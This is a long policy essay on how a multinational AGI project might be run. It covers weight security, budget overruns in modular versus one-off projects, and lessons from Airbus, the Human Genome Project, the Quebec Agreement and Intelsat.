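*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 routes of attack, including bribery and planted employees. For its highest levels of protection, it recommends isolated networks, device inspections, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. AI models have since become good at finding security holes, so the protection needed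 has probably increased.

A limit of one megabit per second would increase the time needed to steal that Llama model from two hours to 75 days, giving guards time to notice. But the same connection could carry answers to only about 600 users at a time, if each received 50 tokens a second. That would be enough for a joint research lab but not for a public service. The limit would also rule out training one model across several members' sites, because those sites would have to exchange large amounts of data.

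Stronger security also slows research. On an isolated network, engineers have to wait for somebody to inspect each new piece of outside software. Researchers who may see only their own part of the work can't easily learn from a colleague's failed experiment. An American top-secret clearance usually takes several months, and it took more than a year at the height of a backlog around 2018. Many AI researchers work outside the country of their birth, so a joint project with strict nationality rules would lose some of the people it most needed.

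### Withheld models and findings

Private developers already decide whom to trust with dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, it wanted the selected organisations to fix their software before others had a model as good at breaking into it. A company can choose such organisations itself. In a joint AI project, each government would want its own banks, power companies and security services included, and the governments would have to agree on a list quickly for the head start to be useful.

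The cryptography results of December 2026 raise a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had asked the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause.

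If a joint project had made such a discovery, every member could reasonably have demanded to see it, since it might affect their own secrets. Any member could also have used it to spy on the others before they replaced their systems. The founders would have to decide in advance who learns of such a finding and how soon, because members could hardly negotiate this afterward without revealing that a discovery had been made.

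### Whether more members mean more leaks

Critics of a joint AI project argue that each additional government brings more officials, contractors and computers for spies to target. Suppose that each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the model's weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* members, or 6 per cent for three members, 17 per cent for nine and 42 per cent for 27. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the risk grows with membership whatever the figure, as long as every member has access to the weights.

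Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes, concedes that more participants could make security harder. But it compares a joint project with private development as well as with a US-only project. Several competing companies also give thieves several targets, and governments may protect one project better than companies protect themselves. The security objection is therefore weaker when a joint project is compared with today's competition than when it is compared with a single national project.

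Forethought would limit the founders to nine countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four are important to chip production. Small groups and intelligence partners have not always kept their secrets. The Five Eyes arrangement has lasted since the 1940s, but a Canadian naval officer sold its secrets to Russia for more than four years, and in 2013 the American contractor Edward Snowden took British files along with American ones. Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime atomic project, and centrifuge designs from URENCO, a uranium company with only three member states, reached Pakistan. Intelligence ties also do not guarantee that partners will share technology. The Pentagon kept the F-35's source code from Britain, Canada and Australia.

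Dividing the weights among members is so far only a proposal. Forethought suggests encrypting them and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, "if technically feasible". A well-established mathematical method can split the encryption key into nine shares, so that any six reveal the key but fewer than six reveal nothing about it. The organisation that manages the internet's address system protects a backup key in a similar way. If each share has the same 2 per cent risk of leaking in a year, the chance that six leak in that year is less than one in 100 million. This assumes the leaks are independent, but a spy who can steal one member's share can probably steal others.

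The protection applies only while the weights are in storage. Chips need the weights in usable form to train or run a model, and an insider at the computing centre might copy them then. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but nobody has shown publicly that this would stop a capable state with access to the building. Asking the founders to unlock the weights before each use would be slow. If their replies took three weeks on average, as in the earlier model of council votes, the sixth of nine replies would arrive after about three weeks. The project would therefore have to leave the weights unlocked for most of a training run and rely on guards and staff checks at the site.

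## One-off designs and repeated modules

Large projects often run late and over budget even when a single government or company is in charge, so some of ITER's and the space station's trouble may have come from what their members were building. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected data on such overruns for decades. He finds that projects assembled from many copies of the same part, such as solar farms, stay close to their budgets, while one-off designs such as nuclear plants often far exceed them. If developing AI is more like building a solar farm, ITER is a poor guide to how a joint AI project would go.

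### The database

Flyvbjerg's database covers more than 16,000 projects of 23 types. Only 8.5 per cent of projects meet both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also deliver the promised benefits, according to *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 of these projects in 126 countries. It divides each project's final cost by the estimate at the final decision to build, after removing inflation. The table shows nine of the 23 project types.

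| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The average for IT is misleading, because the typical IT project comes in on budget and a minority go far over. According to the book, the 18 per cent that exceed their budgets by more than half do so by 447 per cent on average. In the most extreme case, a software job budgeted at 1,500 dollars cost 425,000.

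Flyvbjerg and his co-authors call solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines "modular natives", meaning that their basic building block was modular from the start. The 612 projects of these types overran by 12 per cent on average, and all the others by 54 per cent.

### Learning and survivable failures

People who build the same thing repeatedly can use what they learn from one copy to improve the next. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, describes a programme in Nepal that he helped to plan. It built 20,000 schools and classrooms from three basic designs and finished years early. In solar power, the cost of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time production has doubled. At that rate, a panel costs 41 per cent of its original cost after four doublings (0.8⁴).

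Modules also limit the damage from a failure. In 2014 the satellite company Planet Labs lost 26 of its small satellites when a rocket exploded. It soon replaced them, and the loss hardly affected its business. At Monju, a one-off Japanese reactor, a refuelling machine fell into the reactor vessel in 2010, and engineers needed ten months to get it out. A wind farm can also start selling power before all its turbines are up, whereas a reactor generates no electricity until it is complete.

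However, repetition doesn't guarantee learning. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, studied the 23 Olympic Games since 1960 for which they could find reliable costs. All 23 cost more than the estimate in the host's bid, by 159 per cent on average, and the overruns showed no sustained decline in 64 years. The organisers did pass on practical lessons, such as how to manage crowds. But each Games had a new city and a new organising committee, which disbanded afterwards. By contrast, SpaceX, a permanent company that reuses its designs, went over budget by only 1 per cent on average across 22 missions.

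A joint AI project could repeat the Olympics' mistake if its members took turns hosting the main training runs. Rotation would seem fair and might settle an argument over the site, but each new host would have to relearn what the previous one knew.

Making parts in factories doesn't guarantee that a project will stay on schedule either. Westinghouse designed a reactor to be made in sections for assembly on site, and construction of four of these reactors began in the United States in the 2010s. Late deliveries from the factories caused much of the early delay, and in 2017 the owners of two of the reactors abandoned them half-built.

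### Doubts about the data and the cause

*Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked an influential 2002 article in which Flyvbjerg and two colleagues blamed underestimated transport costs on delusion and deception. According to TransportXtra, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the sample unrepresentative and the baseline for measuring overruns ambiguous, and said no evidence supported deception as a main cause. They accepted that overruns are common. Their criticism concerns older data and a different explanation, so it does not refute the finding about modules. But the choice of baseline still matters, because the space station's price more than doubled before anything reached orbit, and how much of that counts as an overrun depends on which decision one treats as final.

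The projects are also not a random sample. New ones often enter the database because somebody outside gets in touch, as Flyvbjerg told CleanTechnica (2024). For an earlier study of IT, the researchers approached 367 firms, but only 29 supplied data, and the study left out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg argues that organisations willing to share good records probably manage their projects better than most, so the true overruns may be worse. This is plausible, but the size of the bias may differ between solar farms and nuclear plants.

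The grouping is even weaker evidence. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the 23 types by overrun, noticed that the best performers looked modular, and classified the top four as modular natives. Testing whether those four overrun less than the rest is therefore partly circular. Pipelines make up 71 per cent of the modular group, yet their record is almost identical to that of roads, which count as non-modular. IT makes up half of the non-modular group, and without it that group's average overrun falls from 54 per cent to about 33 per cent, still well above the modular group's 12 per cent.

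Solar farms are also simpler and safer than nuclear plants and need less specialised labour, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The examples from Nepal and Planet Labs make the theory believable, but Flyvbjerg picked them to illustrate it. The authors ask other researchers to repeat the test with new data, including on data centres, which their database does not yet cover as a separate type.

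### Data centres and training runs

Flyvbjerg classes server farms as easy to scale up and the space station as a "dumb" project, meaning one that is one-off and slow. Data centres consist largely of identical racks, power units and cooling units. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that factory-made modules cut construction time by about 36 per cent and construction cost by about 8 per cent. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite images of 138 American projects, found that large sites now often take no longer to build than small ones.

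But the land, foundations and grid connection differ at every site. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in 2025. Its main example is a campus in Michigan whose price rose from $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year. The developer did not explain the increase, so part of it may reflect a larger project. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* reports that a $1 billion data centre "routinely" ends up costing $1.3 billion. nPlan sells forecasts of construction delays, so it has an interest in alarming its customers. If its figure is right, a 30 per cent overrun would put data centres closer to Flyvbjerg's ordinary projects than to his solar farms.

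Training runs are harder to classify. A developer trains many models, tests most methods in small runs first, and can keep the same team from one model to the next. Seen this way, each run is a module in a long series. If a run of 10²⁶ operations failed completely, it would waste about 140 million dollars at the prices used earlier, or little more than 1 per cent of a 10-billion-euro budget, so the project could try again.

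The parts of a single training run, though, depend on one another. Laboratories in the Human Genome Project could each sequence their own stretch of DNA, but GPUs have to wait for one another at every step. Software can usually recover from a broken GPU, but a bad choice of data or model design affects the whole run, and small tests don't always reveal the mistake.

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues think dependence between components explains the extreme overruns in IT. They simulated a system of 300 components, in which half had no links to others and one affected 75. In each of 5,000 trials, one random component went over budget and passed its overrun on to everything connected to it. The results had the same general shape as the real data, with a few enormous overruns. The simulation shows that linked components could cause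 this pattern, but it doesn't show that they caused it in the real projects.

A frontier AI project's buildings and chips are mostly modular, and its training runs form a repeated series, but each run and the software behind it carry the kind of risk found in IT projects. The project becomes riskier if it spends most of its money on one enormous run.

### A forecast for a ten-billion-euro project

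Reference-class forecasting corrects a project's own estimate using the record of similar projects. The forecaster chooses a reference class, looks up how far its members overran, and adds enough money to reduce the chance of an overrun to a level the funders accept. Britain's Treasury recommends it. The method is difficult to apply to something new, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) notes that there is no past fleet of fusion plants to use as a class. But planners tend to exaggerate how unusual their projects are. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues suspect that believing a project is unique makes it perform worse.

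Suppose that several governments approve a two-year AI project with a budget of 10 billion euros. One forecaster puts it in the class of modular natives and another in the class of IT projects. For large overruns, both can use the approximation

*P*(*x*) = *q* × (1.5/*x*)ᵅ

where *P*(*x*) is the chance that the final cost exceeds *x* times the budget, for *x* of at least 1.5, and *q* is the share of the class that exceeded 1.5 times. The exponent α describes how quickly larger overruns become rarer. It is 2.63 for modular natives and, converted from the 2022 study, about 1.3 for IT.

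| | Modular natives | IT projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average final cost | €11.2 billion | €17.3 billion |
| Chance of exceeding €15 billion | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of exceeding €20 billion | 4% | 13% |
| Chance of exceeding €50 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| Budget with a 5% chance of an overrun | €18 billion | €41 billion |

The two averages differ by a factor of about 1.5, but the chance of a fivefold overrun differs by a factor of ten. Funders who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of having enough money would need more than twice as much under the second forecast. Even that may be too little, since *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) puts α for IT at 1 or less. With α that low, the fitted curve has no finite average, so the average of past projects is little help in predicting the next one.

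Neither class fits well. The IT projects in the 2022 study had an average budget of 6.6 million dollars, and the largest had 594 million. One could instead split the project into 6 billion euros for data centres and 4 billion for software and training. If each part overran by the average for its class, the average final cost would be 13.6 billion euros, or 14.7 billion with nPlan's figure for data centres.

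These forecasts also assume that the members keep paying until the project delivers what it promised. An AI laboratory can usually stop when the money runs out and release the best model it has. It would then stay within budget, but the members would get a weaker model than they had paid for.

Time matters more than money for keeping pace. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public IT project took 24 per cent longer than planned. That would add almost six months to a two-year project, during which a leading developer would release about two more models. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), the worst sixth of projects ran almost 70 per cent late on average. That would delay a two-year project by nearly 17 months, enough time for five or six models. Data centres are often late too, with 60 per cent slipping by more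 than three months by nPlan's count.

### How much of the ITER comparison survives

ITER's engineering troubles have little relevance to a data centre, where technicians can replace a faulty rack while the others keep running. They are more relevant to a training run, whose parts have to work together. The disputes over money and authority would carry over entirely to an AI project, because they did not depend on the machine.

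Flyvbjerg uses the term "fumbled scale-up" for projects that could be quick but are not. His example is a British venture between the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Netto, which opened only 16 discount shops in three years while its German competitors opened hundreds. Discount shops are easy to copy, but Sainsbury's was busy with an acquisition and suitable sites were scarce.

Europe's AI gigafactories could also be built this way. In the earlier timetable, construction takes 18 of the 45 months between announcement and opening. If modules shortened construction by 36 per cent, they would save about six and a half months, or a seventh of the total. Legislation, national pledges and the tender take the other 27 months, and a treaty organisation would also need time for ratification.

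Modules could save some of this time too, if governments changed what they voted on. A council could approve a standard block of chips, power and cooling once, with a maximum price and a yearly spending limit, and let the director-general order copies as needed. The project would lose this saving if every block needed its own vote and tender, as a one-off design would.

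## Multinational collaborations that moved fast

A few multinational projects have finished on time or early. Airbus's first airliner flew a month ahead of schedule, and laboratories in six countries finished sequencing the human genome two years before their target. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than two years after agreeing to work on it with Britain. It is less clear whether cooperation between governments sped up the work or just did not slow it down.

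### Airbus Industrie

In the mid-1960s American companies held more than 80 per cent of the world market for airliners. European manufacturers were planning several similar aircraft, and none would have sold enough to pay for itself, according to Airbus' *Early days*. In July 1967 French, German and British ministers agreed to develop an airliner together. Roger Béteille, a French engineer, became the project's technical director within days.

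| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1967 | France, Britain and West Germany sign a first agreement, with shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent |
| December 1968 | The companies present a smaller aircraft, the A300B |
| April 1969 | Britain withdraws |
| May 1969 | France and West Germany sign the launch agreement |
| December 1970 | French and German companies found Airbus Industrie |
| October 1972 | First flight |
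| May 1974 | First passenger service |

The original Airbus design had 300 seats and needed a new Rolls-Royce engine, but Rolls-Royce was concentrating on an engine for the American company Lockheed. Béteille could not give orders to the partners' engineers, and he feared that openly proposing a different aircraft would end the project. In mid-1968 he had a small team near Paris quietly design a smaller one that could use existing engines, while everyone else kept working on the official version. This account comes from IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by a French official who helped negotiate the launch agreement and later worked for Airbus.

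Britain's withdrawal removed more than a third of the planned funding, but the project launched seven weeks later. West Germany had offered to pay up to half of the cost if France did the same, according to Airbus' *Trouble and strife*. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor with German financial help.

French and German officials negotiated the launch agreement in three weeks. Charles de Gaulle had just resigned as French president, and they wanted the agreement signed before the election on 1 June, because a new French government and then German elections could have delayed the project until 1970. One of the agreement's drafters, writing for IRSEM, thinks the hurry improved the text because the ministries had no time to change it. He is hardly a neutral judge, but some of the terms did spare the companies a good deal of supervision. Those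 terms later turned out to conflict with German auditing rules.

Under the agreement, the companies decided on the design, the suppliers and the division of work. The governments kept a say only in the choice of engine and the contracts for series production. They lent the companies most of the 2.05 billion franc development budget (at 1968 prices) and paid out the money as the work passed technical stages, without checking what each stage had cost. The companies would repay the loans from sales. No rule guaranteed each country contracts in proportion to its payments, and the agreement had no procedure for leaving.

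The governments had trouble even with the few decisions they had kept. The companies chose an engine from General Electric, but French officials preferred Pratt & Whitney and German officials preferred Rolls-Royce. The compromise made General Electric's engine standard and Rolls-Royce's an alternative, which Rolls-Royce never supplied for the A300. Founding the joint company took almost 19 months, partly because managers at the French partner, Aérospatiale, did not want to give up their leading role. In November 1970 the governments' executive committee decided to withhold all funding from January until the company existed. The partners founded it a month after that decision.

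Béteille gave each partner whole sections of the aircraft that it was good at making. France made the cockpit, the control systems and part of the central fuselage, Germany most of the rest of the fuselage, and Hawker Siddeley the wings. Dutch and Spanish companies later took over smaller parts. Felix Kracht, the German engineer in charge of production, wanted the partners to "execute a given task once, and in a single place". ITER's members, by contrast, divided the work on the same magnets and steel vessel among several countries. Airbus's factories also fitted the wiring and equipment before delivery, so final assembly in Toulouse made up only about 4 per cent of the total work, according to Airbus (2022).

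The managers stayed long enough to use what they had learned. Béteille remained until 1984. Bernard Lathière, who became head of Airbus in 1975, had already led the French delegation on the governments' committee. That committee met only 15 times during the A300's development. A smaller executive committee met about once a month and handled most of the governments' business.

The A300B first flew three years and five months after the launch agreement, which was a month early according to Airbus' *First order, first flight*. Two American rivals, Lockheed's TriStar and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, each took only about two and a half years from launch to first flight, even though Airbus saved time by using an engine already developed for the DC-10. The multinational arrangement therefore did not make Airbus faster than a single company, but it let European companies build an aircraft that none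 of them could easily have paid for alone. The project also kept to its schedule better than Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner, which first flew more than a year late.

Sales took much longer. By November 1974 Airbus had only 19 firm orders, and it did not break into the American market until Eastern Airlines ordered 23 aircraft in April 1978, according to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*. The A300 was still competitive in 1978, but an AI model would have been out of date within months.

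### National divisions and the A380

The division of work that had suited the A300 caused trouble on the A380, a double-deck airliner that Airbus launched in 2000. The French, German and Spanish partners merged that year, and Airbus became a single company in 2001, but its engineers in Hamburg still used an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse. When the German sections reached Toulouse, many of the cables were too short. Airbus delivered the first A380 in October 2007, about a year and a half late, and its parent company expected the delays to reduce its profits by 4.8 billion euros by 2010.

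*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) recommends Airbus as a model for a joint AI company but counts the A380 as a failure. Airbus stopped making the plane in 2021 after delivering 251. The wiring explains the late start better than it explains the poor sales, since airlines increasingly preferred smaller aircraft with two engines. Companies based in a single country can have such delays too. Boeing delivered its first 787 more than three years late, after giving much of the design work to outside suppliers. But the A380 shows how long national habits can outlast a merger. A joint AI project made up of several national laboratories could have the same problem if each kept its own training software.

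### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, had no founding treaty or council of governments. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, started it in 1990 with a 15-year plan. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and public agencies in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China paid for laboratories in their own countries. Each funder could therefore spend more without a vote by the others.

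| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The American agencies begin, aiming to finish in 2005 |
| February 1996 | Scientists and funders agree in Bermuda to release data quickly |
| May 1998 | The biologist Craig Venter announces a private rival, later called Celera |
| October 1998 | The American agencies move the target to 2003 |
| June 2000 | Both sides announce a rough draft |
| April 2003 | The public project announces completion |

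Laboratories in the Human Genome Project divided the work largely by chromosome. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge took several chromosomes, including 20, 22 and X; a French laboratory took 14; and Japanese and German groups shared 21. When China joined in 1999, it took about 1 per cent of the genome, on chromosome 3. A laboratory that fell behind held up only its own stretch, and a faster one could help. Four American centres and the Sanger Centre did most of the sequencing, and their leaders coordinated it in weekly telephone calls.

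These arrangements worked only if laboratories could see one another's results. According to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, biologists had usually kept their data to themselves for as long as they could, and hoarding would have derailed the project. At a four-day meeting in Bermuda, the participants agreed to put sequences in public databases, ideally within 24 hours. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) records that the participants included officials from the main American, British, German and Japanese programmes and the European Commission.

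John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre, and the American biologist Robert Waterston introduced the rule. Researchers studying a small worm had already tried daily sharing, which helped them check quality and coordinate their work, according to Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan. The funders did not finish writing the rule into formal policies until early 1998, but laboratories that were willing and legally able to share their data could follow it before then.

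Venter promised to sequence the human genome in three years with private money. Within days, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the genome. The American agencies moved up their deadline that autumn, and the following spring they moved up the target for a rough draft again. An intergovernmental council like CERN's would have struggled to respond as quickly because it would have had to amend its budget.

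The race explains only part of the acceleration. Sulston (2002) recalls in *The Common Thread* that Waterston had proposed a much faster programme in September 1994, more than three years before Celera. Better sequencing machines also helped both sides. The completion date makes the project look slightly faster than it was, because the 2003 version left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the technology of the time could not read. Other scientists filled these gaps in 2022.

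Having several funders probably made the project faster, because one could raise its spending while the others were still deciding. But Celera produced its draft about two years after its founding, partly by using the public project's data. A joint AI safety lab could accept this drawback of openness, since it would want other developers to use its results. A joint frontier lab that published its methods every day would give up any advantage they brought, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model could do serious harm.

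### The Quebec Agreement

Britain began developing an atomic bomb in 1941 under the code name Tube Alloys, and the United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). The American effort soon became far larger, and in January 1943 American officials sharply restricted the information they gave the British. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation with an agreement they signed at Quebec that August.

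| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the agreement, which takes effect that day |
| December 1943 | Officials settle the detailed rules for exchanging information |
| 4 July 1945 | Britain formally consents to using the bomb against Japan |
| 16 July 1945 | First test, in New Mexico |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the McMahon Act |

Neither Congress nor Parliament voted on the agreement. Its preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gives speed as a reason for pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

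A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian met in Washington. Canada had not signed the agreement, but Churchill sent its prime minister a copy the same day and told him that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian member, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The committee reviewed the work, allocated scarce materials such as uranium and settled disagreements about the agreement's text. Scientists working on the same research problem could exchange information freely, but the committee had to approve special arrangements for sharing details of the large factories.

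General Leslie Groves ran the project under a separate American committee rather than this one. He used vague passages in the agreement to keep many British scientists away from work outside their own field. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, but had no access to the plutonium factory at Hanford. American officials chose the sites, contractors and production methods. Britain consented to the bomb's use in July 1945, but this was largely a formality because the Americans had already decided to use it.

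Cooperation explains little of the Manhattan Project's pace after August 1943. The American government was already building the main sites by then, and it spent about two billion dollars on the project in all, a huge sum at the time. Britain's most important contribution was probably a 1941 report that helped persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible. British scientists later helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union.

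### The McMahon Act

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the secretary of war asked the British for a photocopy, according to the U.S. State Department. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada again promised to cooperate. They ran out of time to write a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement, so Groves and John Anderson, who chaired the British government's advisory committee on atomic energy, drafted an outline for later discussion.

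Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the McMahon Act, which put American atomic research under civilian control and barred the government from sharing most of it with other countries. Britain started its own weapons programme and tested a bomb in 1952. The two governments did not resume close cooperation on weapons until 1958.

The leaders had saved months by not seeking their legislatures' approval, but Congress could undo their work with an ordinary law. Britain had no right to a finished bomb, even though it had sent many of its best nuclear scientists to a project it did not control. A country that sent its researchers to a joint AI project led by the United States would run a similar risk. It could protect itself by insisting on access to each model as the project finished it, and on a legal guarantee from Congress before its researchers left.

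### Conditions for speed

The last row assumes one leading AI model every 90 days, as before.

| | Airbus, A300B | Human Genome Project | Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision-makers | Two governments, then company managers | Heads of funding agencies and five large centres | Groves and a few American officials |
| Dominant member | None formally, though French officials led | United States, with a strong British partner | United States |
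| Division of work | Whole sections of one aircraft | Separate stretches of DNA | Research shared, factories under American control |
| Rival or deadline | American manufacturers, French election | Celera, from 1998 | Germany, then the war with Japan |
| Money | Government loans, repaid from sales | Each funder paid its own laboratories | Almost entirely American |
| From agreement to result | 3 years 5 months (first flight) | 7 years 2 months (Bermuda to completion) | 1 year 11 months (first test) |
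| AI models from one developer in that time | 14 | 29 | 8 |

A joint AI project would certainly have rivals. It could also get its most difficult components from others, as Airbus did with engines, by ordering chips and starting from published models. Its members could copy the Airbus agreement almost directly to limit governments to a few decisions. Governments might, for instance, approve the total budget and the release of dangerous models, and leave chips and training methods to the managers.

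The biggest difference is that all three projects had a fixed target. The genome did not change while laboratories sequenced it, and an aircraft designed in 1969 could still sell in 1978. Tan and colleagues contrast the decades-long product timelines of 1960s aerospace with the quarterly releases of AI companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* concedes in a note that its precedents, which include Airbus and the genome project, "would need to be adapted significantly" to move fast enough.

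Changing requirements would also strain the project's funding. Airbus's governments could agree on one sum for several years because the aircraft's specification changed little, but the same arrangement would soon leave a frontier lab short of money. The Manhattan Project's leaders could keep asking for more, but only one government was paying, and it was fighting a world war. Independent funders like those of the genome project might be the best substitute, provided each could add chips or money without waiting for the rest.

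An AI project would find it harder to match the partners' skills and to divide the work. Airbus's partners had built airliners before they joined, whereas most countries outside the United States and China have no company near the AI frontier. Partners could divide data preparation and safety testing about as easily as sequencing labs divided chromosomes, but the main training run, like a single Airbus wing, would be harder to split.

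### Similar projects that failed

All three cases were chosen because they succeeded, so their shared features may matter less than they appear to. The historian Laurent Warlouzet considers Airbus an exception among European aircraft projects, according to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group*. Europe's first joint space rocket, Europa, also had separate national work packages and a powerful American rival. Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage, but no central manager had enough authority over the whole rocket. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments cancelled it in 1973. Its successor, Ariane, reached orbit on its first flight in 1979. France led that project and paid for most of it.

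Unidata, a computing venture, is closer to AI. Siemens of West Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and CII of France formed it in 1973 to compete with IBM. It broke up two years later, after the French government backed a merger between CII and an American-controlled company. Strong foreign competition gave CII a reason to leave rather than holding the partners together.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the failures matter. Suppose that one joint project in five is fast, and that all the fast projects and 80 per cent of the slow ones have a strong rival. Learning that a project has a strong rival then raises its chance of being fast only from 20 to 24 per cent. Suppose also that every fast project, but only 30 per cent of slow ones, lets the people doing the work act without each government's consent. Learning that a project allows this raises its chance of being fast from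 20 to 45 per cent. Nobody seems to have collected the real percentages, but ITER's troubles before 2015 and Europa's failure suggest that slow projects have this freedom less often than they have a strong rival.

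## Companies chartered by treaty: Intelsat, URENCO and Eurochemic

Governments can promise managers this freedom in the founding treaty. They sign a short agreement on what the venture is for, who owns it and which decisions need their consent, and leave the rest to a company. Three ventures founded between 1957 and 1971 worked roughly this way. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, URENCO enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, and Eurochemic recovered uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit less than eight months after the first governments signed. Eurochemic took more than eight years to open its plant and stopped processing fuel about eight years after that.

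### Intelsat's interim agreements

In 1961, with the Soviet Union ahead in space, President Kennedy promised a worldwide system of communications satellites. Congress authorized it the next year, and the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, was created on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Comsat was a private company, owned half by telephone and telegraph companies and half by the public, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

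American officials then negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the first governments signed on 20 August 1964. There were two texts, both printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed one, which covered purpose, ownership and votes. The other, which covered payments and contracts, was mostly for the bodies that ran each country's telephone service, and Comsat signed it for the United States.

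The governments' agreement needed only two unconditional signatures, so it took effect the same day. A state that still needed its parliament's approval could apply the agreement provisionally. If a state had neither approved the agreement nor applied it within nine months, its signature lapsed and the others took over its share. The deadline seems to have worked, because India, Brazil, Chile, Argentina and Greece all completed the formalities in the last four days.

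Each member had as many votes as its percentage of the costs. The United States had 61, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. New members could take up to 17 per cent in total, reducing existing members' shares in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

A committee of the members had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority of votes decided ordinary matters, and the United States alone held a majority. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed a total at least 12.5 votes above the largest member's. These decisions could not pass without the United States, which also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so some Europeans had to agree.

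If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the extra votes required for the main steps towards a global system fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The United States could then go ahead with those three countries even if all of Europe objected, so Europe could delay a satellite but not stop it. Europe could still block an increase in contributions. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025). Even a frontier AI lab could probably tolerate a 60-day delay.

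### Comsat as manager

Comsat prepared the programme and budget, chose contractors and signed the contracts. It needed the committee's approval for contracts above 500,000 dollars, or 0.25 per cent of the 200 million dollars the members expected to spend. The same proportion of a 10-billion-euro AI project would be 25 million euros.

The agreement required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. Nationality mattered only when bids were comparable in price, quality and delivery time. Comsat was then to spread the contracts roughly in proportion to members' shares. This left much less room for workshare than ITER's treaty did.

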